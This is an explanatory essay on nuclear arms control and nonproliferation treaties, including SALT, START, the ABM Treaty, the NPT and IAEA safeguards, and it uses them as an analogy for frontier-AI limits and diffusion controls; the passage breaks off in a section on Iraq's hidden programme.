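# Nuclear Arms Control and Nuclear Nonproliferation as Separate Regimes, and Whether AI Needs Both

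## Two nuclear problems and the two sets of rules made for them

Nuclear arms control and nuclear nonproliferation are two bodies of international rules about the same weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons the parties already have. It has mostly consisted of treaties in which Washington and Moscow capped their strategic forces, the long-range weapons each can use to hit the other's homeland. Nonproliferation covers measures to keep states or groups without nuclear weapons from getting them. Its main instruments are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and export rules shared by the states that sell nuclear equipment.

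The two sets of rules have developed side by side since about 1970, and both have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, that left those forces without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. The NPT is still in force, but in May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

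### What a first bomb takes

A fission bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction. Each heavy nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and within about a millionth of a second a lump of metal one person could carry releases as much energy as thousands of tonnes of high explosive. Very few materials can sustain such a reaction, and the two that matter are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium. A state that has neither cannot build a bomb, even if its physicists know how.

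Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants, most of which now use gas centrifuges, raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA treats uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as directly usable in weapons, but bomb designers usually want more than 90 per cent because purer material makes a smaller bomb. Plutonium can also be used in weapons. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Friederike Frieß and three colleagues at the International Panel on Fissile Materials give these figures in an appendix to *World nuclear forces* (2026), Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the SIPRI yearbook.

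The bomb's design is less of an obstacle than its material. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of enriched uranium into another down a gun barrel, and its makers trusted the method enough to use it without a full test. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core, which is harder, but a gun is too slow for plutonium. Such designs did not stay secret for long. In 1949 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one within months of the estimate. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-policy grantmaker, recounts this history in the magazine Asterisk and concludes that even countries of modest means could build a bomb if they were determined enough, and that the limiting factor is the enriched uranium or plutonium.

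A first working bomb is the clearest case of a *danger threshold*, a fixed level of capability at which a technology can do catastrophic harm, however far ahead the leaders are. Building one takes little material. The IAEA's accounting unit for highly enriched uranium (HEU), the "significant quantity", is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the point at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb. The world has about 1,240 tonnes of HEU, and Russia and the United States hold all but about 85 tonnes of it.

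Building a bomb is a fixed threshold, but inspectors and exporters police an earlier one, in the use of reactors and centrifuges. Physics narrows the options for that earlier threshold, but states have to agree on where to set it. Frieß and colleagues cite studies in which uranium enriched to just over 10 per cent, about half the IAEA's threshold, would be enough for a practical weapon. They also note that the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel is usable even in a first-generation design. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes over where peaceful use ends, and that states settled the thresholds through political, legal and technical bargaining.

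### From a first bomb to a modern arsenal

A thermonuclear warhead uses a fission bomb as its first stage. Radiation from that explosion compresses and heats a second stage, where light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. The Hiroshima bomb, which used only fission, had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equal to the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The US Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), carries thermonuclear warheads of 300 or 335 kilotons over 13,000 kilometres.

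Several nuclear-armed states are still nearer to the 1945 end of that range. India's and Pakistan's 1998 tests yielded up to 12 kilotons, and Kristensen and Korda find no open evidence that either country has fielded a two-stage weapon. They think nearly all of North Korea's warheads are single-stage fission devices, and there is no public evidence that the country has an operational warhead for its ICBMs. Any of these weapons could still destroy the centre of a city. The larger powers have built weapons with greater yield, range and accuracy, and more of them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) equates the combined yield of the world's usable warheads with that of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs, or about fourteen per warhead.

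Specialists call the growth or improvement of existing arsenals *vertical proliferation*, and the spread of weapons to new owners *horizontal proliferation*. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and a tenth, South Africa, built six and later dismantled them. The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| State | First test | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
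|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | | **4,012** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

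Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes stored warheads that the military could still use, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

All of these are estimates, and some are rough. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Analysts lost the official US and Russian numbers declared under New START when the treaty ended, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put China's arsenal at about 600 in July, while the yearbook put it at 620, a difference too small to matter.

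Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and that most of the decline since then happened in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number that armed forces could use rose by about 130 during 2025. No new state has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea's first test twenty years ago, so current proliferation is almost all vertical.

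### Second strike and strategic stability

Why would a state with several hundred warheads want more? The usual answer starts from the *second strike*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. What counts is the number of warheads that would get through afterwards. In its simplest form:

*R = N × s × (1 − d)*

Here *N* is the number of warheads before the attack, *s* is the share that survives it, and *d* is the share of the survivors that the attacker's missile defences stop. Suppose the weaker side has 300 warheads, a tenth of them survive, and defences stop half of those, so 15 arrive. These values are invented but not unrealistic. If the attacker's defences improve until they stop nine in ten, only three arrive. The weaker side can get back to 15 by hiding its missiles better, which raises *s*, or by expanding its force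 to 1,500 warheads, which raises *N*.

How large *R* has to be is a political judgement. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, quotes the remark and uses the same kind of reasoning to explain why China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. In 2019 China had roughly 290 warheads, and most of its missiles could not reach the US mainland. As Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, it worried about American *counterforce* strikes, which target the other side's nuclear weapons and so lower *s*, and about American missile defence, which raises *d*. Since 2020 China has built some 320 missile silos.

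Some US officials and analysts see China's buildup as a bid for parity, or for the means to coerce its neighbours. The warhead numbers are evidence against a bid for parity, at least for this decade, because SIPRI calculates that even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. The numbers do not settle whether China wants to coerce its neighbours, since a force that can survive an attack is also more useful for making threats.

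When two adversaries each have a secure second strike, neither can protect itself from the other, even by striking first. Much of arms control rests on the uncomfortable idea that neither side should try to escape this condition, called *mutual vulnerability*. A working missile shield would end it by protecting one side. The Federation of American Scientists therefore objects to Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, whose space-based shield it considers "fundamentally incompatible with the idea of accepted mutual vulnerability".

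*Strategic stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first and neither feels pressed to build more. Either part can fail without the other. China's silos are an example of pressure to build, while *launch on warning*, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land, is an example of pressure to fire early. A state that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has reason to adopt launch on warning, but doing so leaves very little time to find out whether an alarm is real. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Defense Department believes China is developing such a posture, with satellites that can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. Leaders still profess a common interest in avoiding a war. Cabello (2026), in *¿Hacia una nueva era nuclear?*, reported in November that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin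 had met and reaffirmed that nuclear war is neither feasible nor desirable.

Stability depends on both sides' forces, so nobody can judge it from one country's arsenal alone. The same 300 warheads may be enough against one adversary and too few against another with better sensors and interceptors. The danger threshold does not depend on anyone else's forces, because a new owner can destroy a city with one bomb.

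### The plan of 1946 and the question for AI

The first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons addressed both problems together. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and wanted to keep the veto, and the plan failed. Robichaud, in Asterisk, thinks it had little chance, since neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Two narrower efforts came out of the failure. One was meant to stop more states from building bombs while leaving existing arsenals in place. In the other, which began in earnest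 two decades later, the two states with the largest arsenals negotiated over how much each could keep.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating AI. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, warns against expecting much from such simple comparisons. Another problem is that the IAEA belongs to the nonproliferation regime. Its inspectors look for the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and the agency has never set a limit on the American or Russian arsenal.

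A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and its capabilities depend on them. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A standard language model needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. *Diffusion* is the spread of an existing capability to more actors, who may train their own model, download one or steal one. *Frontier limits*, the counterpart of arms control, are rules on how capable the leading developers' systems may become, or how fast. *Diffusion controls*, the counterpart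 of nonproliferation, slow the spread of capabilities the leaders already have.

AI may need one set of rules for the most advanced systems, another for the spread of existing capabilities, or both, depending on where the danger lies. If the danger is a race among the leaders, controls on the spread of capabilities will not address it. A limit on the leaders' next model will come too late if the danger is a capability that existing models already have and that many others will have within a few years.

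## What the arsenal treaties limited, and why

American and Soviet negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. Over the next four decades the two sides concluded the agreements in the table below. The unit these agreements counted kept changing, largely because the two sides shifted their competition to whatever each agreement left unlimited.

| Agreement | Unit counted | Main ceilings for each side | How it ended |
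|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile-defence sites, interceptors, radars | Two sites with 100 interceptors each; one site under a 1974 protocol | No end date; the US withdrew in June 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Missile launchers | Silos: US 1,054, USSR about 1,618. Submarine tubes: US 710, USSR 950 | Five-year term ran out in 1977 |
| SALT II (1979) | Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | Never in force; the US stopped observing it in 1986 |
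| START I (1991) | Missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Missiles, bombers and the warheads actually on missiles | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all; 1,550 warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

### Why multiple warheads and missile defences went together

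From 1970, the United States deployed missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), made a first strike look more attractive.

Suppose two sides, A and B, each have 100 missiles in silos. A's missiles carry ten warheads each and B's carry one. A warhead aimed at a silo destroys it with probability 0.8. If A fires ten missiles, it can aim one warhead at each of B's silos. B can then expect to keep 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20 missiles with 20 warheads, while A still has 90 missiles with 900 warheads. If A's missiles carried only one warhead each, A would have to fire all 100 to do the same damage. B could still expect to keep 20 missiles, but A would have none.

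More generally, if each missile carries *m* warheads and each warhead has a probability *p* of destroying a silo, an attacker destroys *m × p* enemy missiles for every one it fires, or eight in this example. The attacker gains on its opponent whenever *m × p* is above one. At *p* = 0.8, two warheads per missile are enough.

B's 20 remaining warheads could still destroy 20 cities, which ought to deter A. But suppose A has 100 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of stopping a warhead. Against B's full force, A would have one interceptor per warhead, and about 50 warheads would get through. Against the 20 survivors, A could fire five interceptors at each warhead. Each warhead would then have a 1 in 32 chance of getting past all five, so on average 0.6 warheads would get through. A defence that could not protect A from B's full force could therefore stop nearly all the warheads left after a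 first strike.

B might respond by putting ten warheads on each of its own missiles. Its 20 surviving missiles would then carry 200 warheads, and about 150 would arrive. But each of B's silos would now be a more valuable target, and B could threaten A's silos just as A threatens B's. Missile defences give both sides a reason to add warheads to their missiles, and the added warheads give both a reason to strike first. If a treaty had limited only defences or only warheads per missile, either side could have restarted the cycle by building up whichever was not limited.

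The example exaggerates the danger by leaving out submarines. Both superpowers had missiles on submarines at sea, which an attacker could not reliably find, so a strike on silos alone would not have disarmed either of them.

### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 banned missile defence of a country's whole territory. Each side could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The U.S. Department of State (1972), explaining the treaty to President Nixon, listed further rules that kept these sites from growing into a national defence. Neither side could develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each interceptor could carry only one independently guided warhead. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could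 help guide interceptors. The parties also promised not to transfer ABM systems, or blueprints for them, to other states.

A July 1974 protocol, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1977), cut the limit to one site for each country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose a site in North Dakota and dismantled the system in 1976, according to a summary by PNND, a network of parliamentarians working on disarmament.

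One hundred interceptors would have been enough to protect side A in the example, but the negotiators allowed that many because the real forces were much larger. If only a fifth of the 1,054 American silos had survived an attack, the United States would still have had about 210 land-based missiles, in addition to the 656 launch tubes on its submarines. A state with only 100 missiles would have had good reason to worry about the permitted Soviet site.

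The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In May 1972 the American delegation formally warned that the United States might have grounds to withdraw under this clause if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* dates the American withdrawal to June 2002, when George W. Bush's administration wanted defences against smaller arsenals such as the one North Korea was trying to build.

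### SALT I and SALT II: counting launchers

The Interim Agreement, the other half of SALT I, froze the number of launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. Neither side could start building new silos after 1 July 1972. Each could add submarine tubes, up to the ceilings in the table, only if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as "a holding action", meant to complement the ABM Treaty and allow time for further talks.

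The *Interim Agreement* (1972) did not limit bombers or mobile land-based missiles. The American delegation dropped its proposed ban on mobile missiles and instead put on record that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The two sides also could not agree on what a "heavy" missile was. The statements attached to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the agreement include an American definition that the Soviet delegation had declined to accept.

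The most serious omission was MIRVs. The State Department assured Nixon that the United States could go on converting silos for the Minuteman III missile and submarine tubes for the Poseidon, both of which carried multiple warheads. By 1979 the United States had 550 launchers for Minuteman IIIs with up to three warheads each. Without digging any new silos, it could therefore deploy as many as 1,650 warheads in silos that would have held 550 single-warhead missiles.

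These omissions help explain why Washington accepted fewer launchers than Moscow. Counting those under construction, the Soviet Union started with about 2,360 launchers and the United States with 1,710. But the United States led in MIRVs and had far more bombers, 574 against 156 in the figures the two sides exchanged later in the decade.

SALT II, signed in June 1979, covered more. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, put silos, submarine tubes and heavy bombers under a single total and let each side choose its own mix. Three smaller ceilings fitted inside that total:

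- 1,320 for launchers of MIRVed missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles
- 1,200 for launchers of MIRVed missiles alone
- 820 for launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles

The treaty also capped the number of warheads per missile. An existing type could carry no more warheads than it had carried in flight tests, and each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile, with at most ten warheads.

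The two sides still disagreed about what to leave out. The Soviet Union said its Tu-22M "Backfire" was a medium-range bomber and should not count. Leonid Brezhnev gave Jimmy Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not make the aircraft capable of reaching the United States, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year.

SALT II was due to last until the end of 1985, but it never entered into force because the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway. In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) said he had decided in 1982 not to undercut SALT while the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He ended that policy in May 1986, complaining that the Soviet Union was deploying a forbidden second new type of missile, encrypting its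 test data and keeping a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, in violation of the ABM Treaty (Reagan Library, 1986). Moscow admitted the radar violation in 1989. The United States planned to break the SALT II ceiling openly by equipping a 131st bomber for cruise missiles without dismantling anything in return (Poindexter, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*).

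### START I and New START: counting warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, gave each party seven years to make deep cuts, in three phases, to at most 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying at most 6,000 warheads. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*, no more than 4,900 of those warheads could be on ballistic missiles. The treaty also limited the missiles' combined *throw-weight*, the load they can send towards their targets, to 3,600 tonnes.

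Several of the sublimits follow from the first-strike calculation. Each side could have no more than 154 heavy land-based missiles, carrying no more than 1,540 warheads in total. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles, and because each carried ten warheads, they were the closest real equivalent to side A's missiles.

START I counted warheads partly by convention. The treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and neither side could load more than that number. The rules for bombers were more lenient. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though each could carry 20, so a load of 3,000 counted as 1,500. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one. Negotiators had less reason to limit bombers strictly because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poor weapons for a surprise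 attack.

The break-up of the Soviet Union delayed START I's entry into force until 1994, and the parties completed its reductions in 2001. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 added a looser limit of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads.

New START replaced both. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) records that the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. It entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and gave the two countries until February 2018 to meet three limits. Each could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The third limit, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, made it harder to keep many empty launchers in reserve for a sudden expansion.

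New START dropped the attributed numbers for missiles and counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each one, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. This overstated the number of weapons on American bombers, which have carried no nuclear weapons day to day since 1992, but greatly understated the number available for them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 weapons for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks. The bomber rule also explains an apparent breach in the first section's table, where the estimates of more than 1,700 deployed warheads for each country include weapons stored at bomber bases.

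New START counted the warheads loaded on each deployed missile, which left room to add more. All 400 deployed American ICBMs carry a single warhead, but about half of them could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that if the United States and Russia filled every missile and bomber, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, although it considers this very unlikely. The treaty also did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range "non-strategic" weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that more than half of each country's usable warheads were outside the deployed total when the treaty expired.

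### What each side could see

Each side monitored the other's compliance with the SALT agreements from outside, without on-site inspectors. They used satellites, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains, and other intelligence. Diplomats called these methods *national technical means*. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled questions about compliance.

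Launchers were a natural unit to limit under these conditions. A silo takes a long time to dig, stays where it is and is visible from orbit, whereas a warhead is hidden under a missile's nose cone. The SALT II negotiators dealt with this by classifying launchers by type. If either side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the missile inside had one warhead. This overstated some forces, but neither side had to inspect the other's missiles. A limit on frontier AI models would also need a unit that outsiders can count.

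The type rule depended on flight tests, and each side followed the other's tests partly through *telemetry*, the measurements a missile radios back in flight. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. Only the side that could not read the signals knew what it was missing, so a dispute was almost inevitable. START I settled the matter by requiring each party to broadcast all its telemetry unencrypted and hand over the recordings, with exceptions for at most eleven test flights a year.

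START I added a system of declarations and spot checks. The two governments exchanged data on the number, type and location of their weapons, and notified each other when they moved, converted or destroyed any. Inspectors then visited sites to check the data. They could count the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles, look for covert assembly of mobile missiles and keep a continuous watch at the factories that made them.

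Spot checks can deter cheating even when inspectors see only a small part of the force. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, inspectors who examined ten missiles at random would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one violation. They would probably miss a single hidden warhead, but a state that cheated on a scale large enough to matter would run a serious risk of being caught.

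Mobile missiles posed a problem because anything that makes a missile easier to count also makes it easier to hit. START I let both sides keep them but confined road-mobile launchers to small areas with no more than ten in each. A government had to open the shelter roofs and display some of its launchers within 12 hours of a request, but never more than a tenth of its road-mobile force at once. In a crisis, it could disperse the launchers and suspend inspections. This protected its second-strike capability, but it also prevented the other side from inspecting when it would most have wanted to.

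New START kept data exchanges, notifications and inspections. Before the pandemic the two countries conducted eighteen inspection visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026). The negotiators had even specified that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape. Visits stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind.

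The last three years of the treaty were an unplanned test of how much satellites and other intelligence can verify alone. In reports quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department said Russia had not engaged in "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". For 2024, however, the department could conclude only that Russia was probably near the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of it. National technical means could rule out a major build-up, but not an excess of a few dozen warheads.

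### Why counting suited two near-equals

Countries with well over a thousand deployed warheads each could tolerate that uncertainty. An extra 50 warheads would have put Russia about 3 per cent over the limit, and the United States could still have retaliated. If a state had only 60 warheads, 50 hidden by its rival would be a much more serious concern.

Rough equality also made it possible to agree on a number. At the signing of SALT II, the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,504. A common ceiling of 2,250 would have required modest cuts from both, 33 by the United States and 254 by the Soviet Union. The United States had more bombers and the Soviet Union more land-based missiles, but a single total let each government trade its strengths against the other's.

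Third countries complicated arms control from the start. In May 1972 the Soviet delegation claimed that the Soviet Union could build more missile submarines if America's NATO allies did. The American delegation rejected the claim, and the talks went ahead because British and French forces were small enough to leave out. China is harder to leave out now. Equal ceilings near 1,550 warheads would let it more than double its arsenal of about 620, while a freeze would keep it permanently behind. In February 2026 Beijing said that its forces were nowhere near the American or Russian level and that it would not join disarmament negotiations for now.

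### Did the ceilings restrain anything?

The main criticism of these treaties is that the two governments mostly wrote down what they already planned to build, then competed in areas the treaties did not cover. Reagan made this case in a June 1986 letter to Congress, writing that SALT had "codified a very major arms buildup". By his figures, the number of Soviet strategic warheads and bombs had quadrupled since 1972.

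SALT II's data support him. In 1979 the Soviet Union had 752 launchers for MIRVed missiles and the United States had 1,046. Under a ceiling of 1,200 they could have added 448 and 154 respectively, so the limit on the most destabilising weapons was above what either side had. But as the competition shifted to quality, the negotiators limited that too, to some extent. SALT II capped the number of warheads per missile and START I limited throw-weight, so the treaties constrained how good a missile could become as well as how many there were.

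Both sides of the American debate made a similar complaint about New START. The Federation of American Scientists, which favours arms control, noted that the treaty did not require either country to destroy any warheads. The New Paradigms Forum calculated in a more hostile assessment, *The "New START" Agreement*, that a country already at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range would have to remove only 150 warheads from deployment, less than 9 per cent, and possibly none once the bomber rule was applied.

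Defenders of the treaties answer that a ceiling is useful even if neither side wanted to exceed it, because each can plan on the other staying below it. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence estimates widen into a range, and commanders plan for the upper end and "probably ask for more stuff". Nuclear forces last for decades, so a mistaken forecast is expensive. The United States designed its current programme to replace its nuclear forces, which will cost about $1 trillion over the next ten years, assuming that Russia's deployed forces would stay level.

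The critics are largely right about SALT's offensive limits. The ABM Treaty is harder to dismiss, since it removed one of the strongest reasons to keep adding warheads. START I required measurable cuts, though the end of the Cold War would probably have produced some of them without a treaty. The benefit of predictability is hard to measure because nobody can observe a build-up that did not happen. Even Reagan seems to have valued predictability. In the letter that dismissed SALT, he promised that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic-missile warheads than the Soviet Union.

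## How other states are kept below the threshold

The arsenal treaties bound two governments that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Almost every other state has promised in the NPT never to get one. The treaty has 191 signatories, by Robichaud's count in Asterisk. Inspectors check whether states keep the promise, and the countries that sell nuclear equipment try to make it hard to break.

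### What the treaty requires

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

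| Article | Whom it binds | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | No transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, to anyone; no help to a non-nuclear-weapon state in getting them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | No receiving, making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and no seeking help to make them |
| III.1 | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
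| III.2 | All parties | No export of nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards |
| IV | All parties | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, within the limits of Articles I and II, and a duty to help others use it |
| X | All parties | A right to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised a state's supreme interests |

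Nothing in the table limits how many weapons the five may have. Their only commitment on that subject is the promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith. Under Article I, they may help one another design weapons, as long as they do not transfer the weapons themselves. Articles I and II also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", because a nuclear charge made for digging a harbour would also work as a bomb.

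The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so it cannot lapse as New START did.

France and China stayed out of the treaty until 1992, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined during the 1990s. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The cut-off date gives India and Pakistan little reason to join, since they could enter only as non-nuclear-weapon states and would have to give up their arsenals. To move the date, a majority of all the parties would have to agree, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

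### How safeguards work

*Safeguards* are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states accept them on all their peaceful nuclear material, under agreements that follow a standard model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). An older type of agreement covers only specified facilities or materials, as an IAEA paper comparing the two explains. India, Israel and Pakistan still have the older type, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five nuclear-weapon states have volunteered some of their facilities for inspection but can withdraw material from safeguards.

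A government starts by declaring its nuclear material and describing each facility that handles it. It must also report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Ore in a mine does not count as nuclear material, and the full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

Operators then keep accounts of the material and close them at regular intervals:

*MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

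MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". At a power reactor, fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count, so MUF should be zero. At a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes and tanks in solution, and measurement errors add up. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, its records could easily be off by 80 kilograms even if nobody has taken anything.

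An error of that size is ten times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, which is 8 kilograms. For uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU and 75 kilograms in uranium enriched below 20 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, with a false alarm in one balance in twenty, the plant would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms (8 ÷ 3.3), or 0.03 per cent of its yearly throughput. Accounting alone is unlikely to achieve this at a large plant, so inspectors also draw up balances more often and monitor the process itself.

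Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can be made with less than the significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum, and that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often and its members would have to pay for the extra visits, so the threshold inspectors use depends partly on budgets.

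On site, inspectors compare the facility's records with the material there. They count items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists ways to defeat these checks, such as dummy fuel assemblies, falsified records, and material borrowed from another plant for the duration of an inspection. How often inspectors should visit depends on how fast a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The glossary puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for the weapon.

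One gap in the safeguards is that a government may remove material from them for a military use its agreement does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to use the material in explosives.

Inspectors cannot stop a diversion. They report a suspected violation through the agency's director general to the 35 states on its Board of Governors, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can then order sanctions, as it has against North Korea and Iran. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and those five are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. Baruch had tried to rule out such a veto in 1946.

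### What Iraq hid

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, international teams discovered that it had a secret weapons programme. The inspectors had checked that Iraq's declarations were correct but had few ways to tell whether they were complete. In the same decade, the IAEA learned that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium.

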